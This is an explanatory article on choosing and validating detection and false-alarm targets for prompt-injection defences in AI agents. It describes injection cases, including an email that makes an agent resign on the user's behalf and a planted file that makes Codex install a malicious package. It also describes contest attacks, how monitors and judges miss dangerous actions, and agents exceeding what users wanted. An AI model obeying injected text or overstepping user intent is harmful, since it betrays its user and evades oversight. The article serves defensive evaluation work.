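# Setting and validating detection and false-positive targets for prompt-injection defences in AI agents

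## What an agent security layer does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page, run a command or send a message. Tool output is the text a tool returns, such as an email, a search result or a database record. The agent adds this text to the context that holds the user's request, and the model picks its next step based on everything in that context. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text in content the agent will read.

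A security layer is software around the agent that inspects its inputs, tool calls or outputs and can log them, block them or ask a person about them. Developers who add one often give it a numeric target, such as detecting 60 to 70 percent of prompt injections or 90 percent of credential harvesting attempts. Credential harvesting means getting an agent or its user to expose passwords, keys or tokens to an attacker. These targets are hard to interpret without knowing which text the layer inspects and which errors the figure includes.

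### How an injection redirects an agent

OpenAI trained a language model to search for prompt injections that work against the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that it found. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent opens the mailbox to do so, finds the planted email and treats its instructions as authoritative. It resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

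The attacker only had to get text in front of the agent, without breaking into any system, and the user typed nothing suspicious. OpenAI lists many ways to deliver such text, including emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page. The model cannot reliably distinguish this material from its instructions because, as Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the position of a piece of text does not determine whether it is an instruction or data.

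Attackers have started to use prompt injection outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that another firm, Forever Security, found an instruction file planted on a customer's computer to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package.

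### Where a layer can inspect the agent's work

A developer can place checks at four points: on the user's input, on tool outputs, on the tool calls the model proposes, and on outgoing data. In the resignation case, a scan of the user's message finds nothing, because a request for an out-of-office reply is harmless. A scan of tool outputs could detect the injection, because those outputs contain the attacker's text. A check on proposed tool calls can stop the email to the chief executive, which the user never requested, even if no earlier check recognised the injection. A filter that searches outgoing text for passwords and keys lets the resignation letter through, because the letter contains neither.

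OpenClaw PRISM, a security layer for agents that run on the OpenClaw gateway, has checks at all four. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes ten hooks (places where the layer's code runs) in five phases:

- When a message arrives, PRISM scores its wording. It scores the text again before the model's prompt is built, and if enough suspicion has accumulated it adds a warning not to obey instructions found in fetched content.
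- Before a tool runs, fixed rules can refuse the call, for example because it touches a protected file or a private network address.
- After a tool returns, PRISM scores the output. A language model then examines only the outputs that the quick scoring found suspicious.
- Before a message leaves, PRISM searches it for credential patterns.
- The remaining hooks do maintenance, such as restoring the accumulated risk scores after a restart.

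The scores add up until they expire after a set time, so several mildly suspicious items can together cause PRISM to block high-risk tools even if none would alone.

Li's preliminary results, from small sets of hand-written cases, illustrate how much a reported percentage depends on which cases are tested. On 80 cases, 44 of them attacks, the full PRISM system blocked 95.5 percent of the attacks and wrongly stopped 5 of the 36 harmless cases. Without the separate proxy that controls who may call which tool, it blocked 54.5 percent of the attacks. The difference is 18 attacks, which is also the number of cases written to test the proxy with unauthorised callers, forbidden tools and dangerous commands. Such cases need not contain any injected text, so the 95.5 percent is not a detection rate for prompt injection.

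### The main kinds of check

Pattern matching compares text with a list of rules. PRISM's quick scoring, for example, normalises the characters, strips invisible ones, and adds up weights for phrases used to override instructions or extract secrets. This takes well under a millisecond, but harmless text can contain the same phrases. When Li ran PRISM's scanner with simulated model verdicts, the four remaining errors were all harmless texts, including training and reporting material, that scored so high that the scanner never called the model.

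A small trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples of injected and harmless text and gives each item a score. Liu tested fifteen, ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and says this defence takes the least effort to deploy because neither the agent nor its model has to change. Classifiers can flag text that contains no instruction. In one test task, a user asks a banking agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation that the password has changed, and PIGuard, one of the fifteen, gives it the maximum score of 1.00. If the layer drops whatever the classifier flags, the user's task fails even though there was no attack.

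A language model used as a judge answers a question written in plain language. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that instead checks the actions the company's coding agent proposes. This judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool outputs so that injected text cannot reach the judge, and removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action. Judges are slow by comparison. When Li connected PRISM's scanner to a locally run model, the slowest 5 percent of cases took more than 12 seconds.

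A fixed rule on actions ignores wording and checks only which program, file or destination the agent's next action involves. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of agents under indirect injection, pairs such a rule with pattern matching on the prompt. The rule decides whether a tool may run. Pattern matching is added because the model has already read the malicious text by the time it proposes a tool call, and that text may have shaped its plan and its answer to the user. Rules are predictable, but how well they work depends on what their writers foresaw. For example, a rule that checks only whether an agent may send email would also let it send a resignation letter the user never asked for.

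These four are not the only kinds. For example, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looks for signs of injection in the model's internal activations. Most layers combine several kinds. Meta's LlamaFirewall, described in Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, has a small classifier that drops a poisoned web page if it detects the injection. If the classifier misses it, a second component compares the agent's behaviour with the user's goal and halts the agent when the two diverge, ideally before the agent sends any request.

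### Counting the errors

Each of these checks can err by passing an attack or by flagging something harmless. Suppose a layer screens 10,100 items, of which 100 are attacks. The counts below are invented but plausible.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 165 | 9,935 | 10,100 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the layer flags, here 65 / 100 = 65 percent. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacks it does not flag, here 35 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 100 / 10,000 = 1 percent.

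Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 65 / 165 = 39 percent. The person who reads the alerts therefore finds that about three in five are false alarms, even though the false-positive rate is only 1 percent, because harmless items outnumber attacks by a hundred to one. Prevalence, the share of all screened items that are attacks, is 100 / 10,100, or about 1 percent. If prevalence were lower, precision would be lower too.

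Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless when attacks are this rare. The layer in the table classifies 9,965 of 10,100 items correctly, or 98.7 percent. A layer that never flagged anything would classify 10,000 correctly, or 99.0 percent, but would catch no attacks.

Both the 65 percent and the 1 percent depend on how the developer sets the detector. Classifiers and many judges return a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the detector flags an item. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. A detection rate quoted without its false-positive rate is therefore not very informative, since any detector reaches 100 percent if it flags everything. The usual remedy is to report detection at 1 percent false positives, which is the detection rate at the threshold where 1 percent of harmless items are flagged. The same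 trade-off appears without a numeric threshold. When Anthropic added a slower second stage to its judge to reduce false alarms, the share of harmless actions blocked fell from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but the share of dangerous actions let through, in a small set of real cases, rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

The error rates in the table also depend on what each row counts as an item. An item may be a single tool output, but users care about tasks, and an agent may read several outputs to finish one task. Liu therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any output the agent reads during it. The blocked-task rate is the share of harmless user tasks that are blocked, and it can be well above the false-positive rate per item.

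The other choice is where the 100 attacks come from. Static attacks come from a fixed list, whereas an attacker revises adaptive attacks after seeing how the defence behaves. Liu used static attacks from public benchmarks and describes the resulting detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

### Detection is not the same as stopping the attack

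The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. It can differ widely from the miss rate, though people often treat the two as the same. The agent may ignore an attack that the layer missed, or carry out an attack that the layer flagged if the layer only logs the flag.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap with results from a public contest run by Microsoft and several research institutes. Participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to trick it into sending a particular message. In the main phase, 180,000 of the emails that reached the model went undetected. Only 7,200 of those (4 percent) got the assistant to call its email tool, and about 3,000 got it to send the right content to the right address. The other 183,000 emails that reached the model were flagged as attacks, but the organisers still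 recorded how the model responded to them. Of these, 34,000 (19 percent) triggered the tool, and 21,400 would have succeeded completely if the flag had not counted as a block.

The contest's defences flagged only about half of the emails, but that half included nearly nine tenths of the successful attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues read this as a trade-off for the attacker between evading detection and achieving the goal. An email blunt enough to manipulate the model is often blunt enough to be detected. However, the totals pool many combinations of model and defence, including a defence that doesn't detect injections but reformats emails to make them less effective, so the number of unflagged emails is not an exact count of what detectors missed. The pattern may also not hold for more compliant agents, where nearly every missed attack succeeds. Help Net Security reports that in Forever Security's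 tests, Codex followed the planted file in more than 90 percent of attempts.

The relation can be written in one line. Let *d* be the detection rate, *a* the share of missed attacks that succeed anyway and *b* the share of flagged attacks that still succeed:

attack success rate = (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

Suppose a layer has the 65 percent detection rate from the table and the agent obeys nine injections in ten. If the layer blocks everything it flags, *b* is zero and about 32 attacks in 100 succeed. If it only logs what it flags, *b* is 0.9 and 90 succeed. If the layer blocks and the agent obeys only one missed injection in 25, one or two attacks in 100 succeed, at the same detection rate.

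Logging without blocking is a standard setting. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes an "Annotate only" option for the company's injection detector, Prompt Shields. The option returns the detector's verdict and leaves the content in place. Developers use such settings for shadow mode, which means running a detector on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Other responses fall between logging and blocking. When the classifier that scans tool outputs in Claude Code flags something, Anthropic passes the output to the agent with a warning, so *b* depends on whether the agent heeds the warning. When the judge flags a proposed tool call, the call does not run, but the agent gets the reason and can try another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and hands the decision to a person.

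## How developers choose a target and what the target must specify

No public plan, standard or product document appears to set or derive a target of 60 to 70 percent for detecting prompt injections or 90 percent for detecting credential harvesting. General testing guidance does not give a figure either. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security vendors and test laboratories, circulated a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) in June and, according to its *Documents* page, adopted them on 2 September. The draft explains how to classify the outcome of each test but sets no pass mark.

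Developers therefore have to get the target from somewhere else. They can copy a detector's published score, limit false positives and accept the resulting detection rate, work back from the harm they could tolerate, or estimate what a first version can do.

### Copying a published score

A published score is easy to look up and shows that a detector has reached that figure on one test, but the figure depends heavily on the test.

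OpenAI's Guardrails is a set of checks that developers can put around an agent. One of them uses a language model to judge whether each tool call and tool output fits what the user asked for. The check's documentation, *Prompt Injection Detection*, reports results on 1,000 synthetic agent traces, 500 of which contain something the check should flag. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the check detects 98.6 percent of those at 1 percent false positives. It detects 99.8 percent with GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 and none with GPT-4.1 nano.

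On this test, GPT-4.1 nano can catch 80 percent of the attacks at a threshold where 98.2 percent of what it flags is an attack. That means about 7 false alarms among the 500 harmless traces, while a 1 percent limit allows only 5. The model probably gives those harmless traces the same top confidence as most of the attacks, so no threshold can remove the false alarms without also removing the detections. A developer might copy the 98.6 percent and then switch to GPT-4.1 nano, the fastest model OpenAI tested, to save about a third of a second per check. At 1 percent false positives, that developer's detection rate would fall to zero.

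The even split between attacks and harmless traces also makes precision look far better than it would be in use. The table shows what precision would be if attacks were rarer and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same.

| Model and setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 50% are attacks | If 1% are attacks | If 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini at 1% false positives | 98.6% | 1% | 99% | 50% | 9% |
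| GPT-4.1 nano at 80% detection | 80% | 1.5% | 98% | 36% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano at 95% detection | 95% | 42% | 70% | 2% | 0.2% |

At the setting in the last row, the check flags about two in five harmless traces, although a precision of 70 percent sounds tolerable for a sensitive detector.

The 500 positive traces are not all injections, either. OpenAI counts a trace as positive if the agent calls an unrelated function, does something harmful that nobody requested, or receives private data unrelated to the request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a half-hour meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. A trace like this needs no injected text, and the mismatch is easy to see. A developer can learn little from the score about how well the system detects an injection that only changes the recipient of an email the user did ask for. The documentation's sample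 configuration sets the threshold at 0.7, but the results do not include the threshold that produced 1 percent false positives, so a developer who copies the configuration cannot assume it will get the same score.

Other published scores come with a much higher false-positive rate. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* reports that DKnownAI Guard, apparently its authors' own product, detects 96.5 percent of attacks and correctly passes 90.4 percent of harmless items, so it wrongly flags the other 9.6 percent. The attacks include requests for hate speech and pornography as well as injections. If a developer takes 96.5 percent as a detection target and adds a 1 percent limit on false positives, this test provides no evidence that both can be met together. Meta's published score for its Prompt Guard 2 classifier needs the same scrutiny before anyone adopts it as a target.

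### Starting from false alarms or from harm

A developer can set a limit on false positives using only harmless traffic, which any working agent produces in quantity. Users also notice false positives directly, and they will look for a way around a defence that keeps interrupting them. The weakness of this method is that the developer must accept whatever detection rate the detector achieves at that limit. If it catches 20 percent of attacks, the developer still doesn't know whether that is enough.

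Working back from harm is the only one of the four methods that explains why a figure would be enough. Suppose that *N* attacks a year reach the agent, that a share *a* of missed attacks succeed, and that the layer blocks everything it flags. If the organisation can tolerate *H* successful attacks a year, then

required detection rate = 1 − *H* / (*N* × *a*)

If a developer expects 200 attacks a year and can tolerate five successes, an agent that obeys a quarter of missed injections needs a layer that detects 90 percent of attacks. The required detection rate falls to 37.5 percent if the agent obeys only 4 percent of missed injections, and rises to about 97 percent if it obeys 90 percent.

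The accuracy of these answers depends on their inputs. Nobody knows *N* before deployment, and *a* changes with the model and the attack. The harm from a single success is easier to estimate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's effective blast radius as the harm still possible after the organisation enforces its security controls. It defines the maximum completed effect as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

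OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. Requiring approval for each message limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records, and any other permitted routes out remain open. If the maximum completed effect would be intolerable even once, *H* is zero and the formula requires 100 percent detection. The developer should then restrict what the agent can do, because no detector can be relied on to catch everything.

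### Shipping a first version: Claude Code's auto mode

A team building its first layer of defence may set its target by estimating what it can detect, and a range such as 60 to 70 percent looks like that kind of estimate. The team can probably meet this target and measure later versions against it, but the estimate doesn't show whether that much detection is worth having. Anthropic addressed that question for Claude Code by comparing its judge with what users would otherwise do.

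In auto mode, the judge decides whether the coding agent's riskier actions may run, so the user does not have to approve each one. Only actions that the judge's fast first stage flags go on to the slower second stage. Anthropic published error rates from three test sets in March 2026.

| Test set | Cases | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
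| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic does not report setting a numeric limit in advance on either missed dangerous actions or false alarms. It argued for releasing auto mode on the grounds that users already approved 93 percent of permission prompts and some had turned the prompts off altogether. For people who had turned them off, a judge that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes that the judge is arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully, and it advises against using auto mode in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. It also argues that false alarms do little damage, because the agent usually finds another way after a refusal. The launch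 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented the feature as a research preview.

This is a sensible argument for releasing a product, but it does not give an injection detection rate. In the 52 real cases, the agent overstepped while trying to help, and no attacker was involved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as having the user's consent. The generated attempts resemble actions an attacker might want, but the test starts from the action, not from injected text. Anthropic published no error rates for the separate classifier that scans tool outputs for injections.

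In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session, during which the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers also became less careful, refusing about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to read closely, but the gap between them and auto mode is very large.

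Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These figures come closer to measuring harm than a detection rate does, but users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

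The result most relevant to prompt injection came from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows prompt injection on his weblog, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. The results do not establish that it has, and they are weak evidence for auto mode in particular because the attacks almost never succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09 percent, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

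The same scenarios were a better test of the equivalent gate in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when the model had full access and 5.83 percent of the time when the gate was on. This suggests the gate prevented roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

### How the mix of attacks changes the score

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts they wrote for software operations tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope or acceptable risk is not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 17 percent in Anthropic's own test. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a fundamentally different workload and do not claim that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

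Part of the gap arises because some actions never reach the judge. Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the judge, and 36.8 percent of the actions were such edits. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, for example, agents made the same change by editing a state file. Among the 160 actions that did reach the judge, it still missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should act and when they should hold back, fairly objects to the second figure because blocking a safe action may be the right decision when the user's authorisation is ambiguous.

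Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of injections that openly command the agent to override its instructions, but only 5 percent of injections that read like ordinary requests. Its overall score is the average of the two rates, weighted by each type's share of the test, so changing the mix alone can move the score anywhere from 5 to 80 percent.

| Overt commands | Ordinary-looking requests | Overall detection rate |
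|---|---|---|
| 80% of attacks | 20% of attacks | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 5 = 65% |
| 20% of attacks | 80% of attacks | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20% |

Both rows use the same detector. It meets a 60 to 70 percent target when overt commands make up about 73 to 87 percent of the test, so whoever assembles the test largely decides whether the detector passes.

The mix also affects which improvements look worthwhile. If the developer raises detection of overt commands from 80 to 100 percent, the score on the first mix rises from 65 to 81 percent, even though 95 percent of the ordinary-looking requests still get through. The same improvement raises the score on the second mix only from 20 to 24 percent. If detection of overt commands stayed at 80 percent, the detector would have to catch about 61 percent of the ordinary-looking requests, up from 5 percent, to score 65 percent on the second mix.

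It is safer for a developer to require a minimum detection rate for each attack category than to match the test to the mix of attacks seen in practice. Few organisations have enough confirmed attacks to estimate that mix, and attackers can change it by switching to whatever gets through. AMTSO's draft also asks testers to report results per category.

### What a target has to state

Two people should be able to test the same layer against a target and agree on whether it passed. For that, the target needs to state:

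- What counts as one item, such as a tool output, a proposed tool call, a session or a task. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a refusal. This is compatible with blocking 0.4 percent of harmless calls, because a session can contain many calls and some refusals are correct.
- Which attacks are in the test, where they came from and how many there are of each type. Under AMTSO's draft, an attack is normally a valid case only if it can achieve its harmful outcome with the security product absent or disabled. Otherwise a layer could be blamed for missing attacks that were never going to work.
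- How the developer sets the threshold, and on what data. Choosing it after seeing the test results makes the score look better than it will be on new attacks.
- The highest acceptable false-positive rate and the harmless material used to measure it. AMTSO's draft recommends including legitimate work that looks risky, such as a credential scan that a developer requested or a bulk export to an approved internal destination.
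- What the layer does when it flags something. AMTSO's draft separates attacks that the product prevented from attacks that it detected but did not prevent. An alert that arrives after the data has left does not count as prevention, and a refusal by the model itself counts as neither detection nor prevention by the product.
- What the attacker knows and can do, including whether the attacks are static or adaptive. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the judge in response. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.
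- How much confidence the result must carry, usually as a confidence interval. In Anthropic's set of 52 real cases, a single case moves the miss rate by about two percentage points.

"Detect 65 percent of injections" leaves all seven open. For an agent that handles email, a complete version might read:

> The layer scans each tool output before the agent reads it. It flags at least 65 percent of overt override commands and at least 65 percent of injections that read like ordinary requests. The test contains 400 attacks of each type from sources named in the test plan, and every one has succeeded against the agent with the layer switched off. Before the test, the developer fixes the threshold at the lowest value that flags no more than 1 percent of harmless tool outputs in a sample of the agent's own traffic. The developer checks that limit on a second sample, which includes legitimate messages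 about passwords and security. The layer withholds every flagged output from the agent and notifies the user. The attacker knows that a detector exists but cannot see its verdicts or revise an attack in response. The layer passes if the 95 percent confidence intervals lie entirely at or above 65 percent for each type of attack, and entirely at or below 1 percent for false positives in the second sample.

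The detector in the worked example fails this test on either mix because it flags only 5 percent of the attacks that look like ordinary requests. Its developer could lower the requirement for that type of attack, but anyone who read the target would then see that the requirement was lower.

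## Setting the false-positive limit first

The example target for an email agent allowed the layer to flag 1 percent of harmless tool outputs, a rate at which researchers often quote detection. That limit is usually far too high for an agent in regular use, because the agent may read thousands of harmless outputs for each one that carries an injection.

### Why rare attacks make false alarms dominate

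Precision depends on three quantities. With prevalence π, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = π × *d* / (π × *d* + (1 − π) × *f*)

The term π × *d* is the share of everything the layer screens that raises a true alarm, and (1 − π) × *f* is the share that raises a false one. If attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the share of false alarms is roughly *f*. The share of true alarms cannot exceed π, however good the detector is. Attacks make up more than half of the alarms only when *f* is below roughly π × *d*.

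Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the software detects both, a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent makes one alarm in three false. At 0.1 percent, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected staff to stop responding well before false alarms became that common.

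An agent that reads tool outputs is in a similar position. Suppose a service handles 25,000 tasks a day and reads four outputs per task. If 10 of those 100,000 outputs carry an injection and the layer detects 65 percent of them, it catches 6.5 a day on average. The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 65% detection | Precision at 100% detection |
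|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.65% | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 6% | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 39% | 50% |

At a 1 percent false-positive rate, a reviewer reads about 155 alarms for each real injection found. Catching every attack at that rate would reduce the number only to about 101. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would improve precision much more.

Published tests tend to hide this because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's behaviour. In test sets that included both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

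They then tested their own detectors on finished sessions. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9 percent of the time. But if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, this detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6 percent. That 2 percent is 200 times the prevalence assumed for the 100,000 outputs.

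Precision also ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent when Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. They also ran AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal. With an open Llama model and the standard alert rule, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be real at a 2 percent attack rate.

### How often real content carries injections

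The most careful measurement for web pages is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 1 in 124,000. This is a lower bound, because the search would miss injections worded differently.

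An agent could meet injections more or less often than that, depending largely on which sites it visits, because the 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts. Many of the injections are also not attacks on the agent's user. Site operators wrote about 80 percent of them, and the most common template tells the model to return random numbers.

The search illustrates the base-rate problem. Of the 20,350 pages it matched, 10,674 contained no injection, so more than half of the alarms were false. This happened even though the false-positive rate was about 0.0009 percent, far below what developers usually require of a detector.

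Google ran into the same difficulty when its threat intelligence teams scanned Common Crawl in 2026. A simple search returned mostly harmless text, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Google reported a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not say what share of pages contained them.

The rates are much higher on Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other. *Moltbook Risk Assessment* counted 506 posts with hidden instructions, or 2.6 percent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, that count covers the network's first 72 hours. Keane's student paper, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), found injections in 10.07 percent of 137,014 items. Keane reports 18.85 percent for an earlier sample and attributes the difference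 to sampling and one very active agent. But the paper's counts for that sample, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, give 8.8 percent, so the drop may not be real.

No comparable rate for ordinary email appears to be public. That is a serious gap, because many agents read email and anyone can send it.

These prevalence measurements range from 1 in 124,000 to 1 in 10. With 65 percent detection and 1 percent false positives, about 1 in 1,900 alarms would be real at the web rate, compared with 63 percent at the lower Moltbook rate and 88 percent at the higher one. A developer who doesn't know the prevalence can't predict precision to within a factor of a thousand.

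### A limit from review capacity

The number of false alarms is much easier to predict. A layer that screens 100,000 outputs a day with a 1 percent false-positive rate raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, whether ten of the outputs carry injections or none do. A developer can therefore set the false-positive limit before knowing anything about attackers, as long as someone has decided how many alarms the organisation can handle.

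If reviewers can look at *C* alarms a day and the layer screens *N* items, then

highest false-positive rate ≈ *C* / *N*

Suppose the service has one reviewer, who has about four hours a day to review alarms and takes five minutes on each. The reviewer can handle roughly 50 alarms a day, and 50 / 100,000 is 0.05 percent, a twentieth of the limit in the example target. Some of those alarms will be real attacks, so the false-positive limit is slightly lower, about 0.04 percent if the layer catches 6.5 attacks a day.

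Reviewers may stop paying attention to alarms even when they have time to check them all. At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent and the assumed prevalence, about one alarm in nine is real. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms intrusion analysts tolerate, so he used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. To keep false alarms to half of all alarms, the service would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0065 percent, which is 6 or 7 false alarms a day.

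Unlike the 0.05 percent limit, that stricter figure depends on the assumed prevalence. It makes sense to start from reviewer capacity and tighten the limit later if reviewers begin closing alarms without reading them. The limit also has to fall as the service grows. If traffic doubles and the reviewer's hours stay the same, the limit drops from 0.05 to 0.025 percent.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

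Users notice false alarms when a task fails. If a task involves *n* outputs and each harmless output has an independent chance *f* of a flag, then

blocked-task rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a false-positive rate of 1 percent per output, 3.9 percent of tasks that read four outputs would hit a false alarm, or about 985 of the 25,000 tasks each day. At the same rate, an agent that reads 20 outputs per task would hit one in 18 percent of its tasks. At 0.05 percent per output, false alarms would block about 0.2 percent of the four-output tasks, or 50 a day.

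The formula also works backwards. To keep the blocked-task rate at or below *B*, the developer needs

*f* ≤ 1 − (1 − *B*)^(1/*n*)

For a blocked-task rate of 1 percent, this gives about 0.25 percent with four outputs per task and 0.05 percent with 20.

In practice, false alarms are seldom independent. Outputs within one task often come from the same mailbox or tool, so whatever makes a detector flag one tends to make it flag the others. The same number of false alarms then affects fewer tasks. If the 1,000 daily false alarms always came four to a task, they would block 250 tasks, or 1 percent. The share of tasks the service wrongly blocks is therefore between 1 and 3.9 percent.

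The size of this effect varies by detector in Liu's results. The test had 339 harmless outputs in 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task. PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the outputs, which would block about 70 percent of tasks if the flags were independent. It actually blocked 59.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 51 to 70 percent, so the evidence of clustering for PIGuard is fairly weak. The evidence is clearer for Meta's older Prompt Guard 1, which flagged 31.9 percent of outputs but blocked only 53.6 percent of tasks, compared with about 74 percent if its flags were independent. ProtectAI v2 showed almost no clustering. Part of each gap may reflect unequal task lengths, because a long task with several false alarms still counts as one blocked task.

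When false positives cluster, the average is lower but the people affected have a worse experience. Someone who works with password resets or security reports all day may have most of their tasks blocked, while a colleague in another department never sees an alarm. A developer who looks only at the overall rate will miss this difference.

### What a flag sets off

The number of false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. The table gives examples for the 100,000 outputs. The tolerances are assumptions that developers should replace with their own. The last column is calculated from them using the formulas above, assuming that false alarms are independent.

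| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Assumed tolerance | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | A stored record that nobody has to read | 1,000 records a day | 1% |
| Ask the user | An interruption | 1% of tasks | 0.25% |
| Drop the item | Missing information, possibly a failed task | 0.5% of tasks | 0.13% |
| Send it to a reviewer | Five minutes of staff time | 50 alarms a day | 0.05% |
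| Stop the task | All the work done so far | 0.1% of tasks | 0.025% |

Logging can be used with the highest false-positive rate, but it prevents nothing by itself. Dropping a flagged item can do more damage than its place in the table suggests. If the layer drops a payment confirmation, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and make it again. A developer might therefore drop flagged web pages but ask a person about flagged confirmations.

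The response also explains how Claude Code can work with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, eight times the reviewer's limit. The agent can try another approach after a refusal, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry. Anthropic acknowledges that the same rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session. In a session with 100 judged calls, that rate would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

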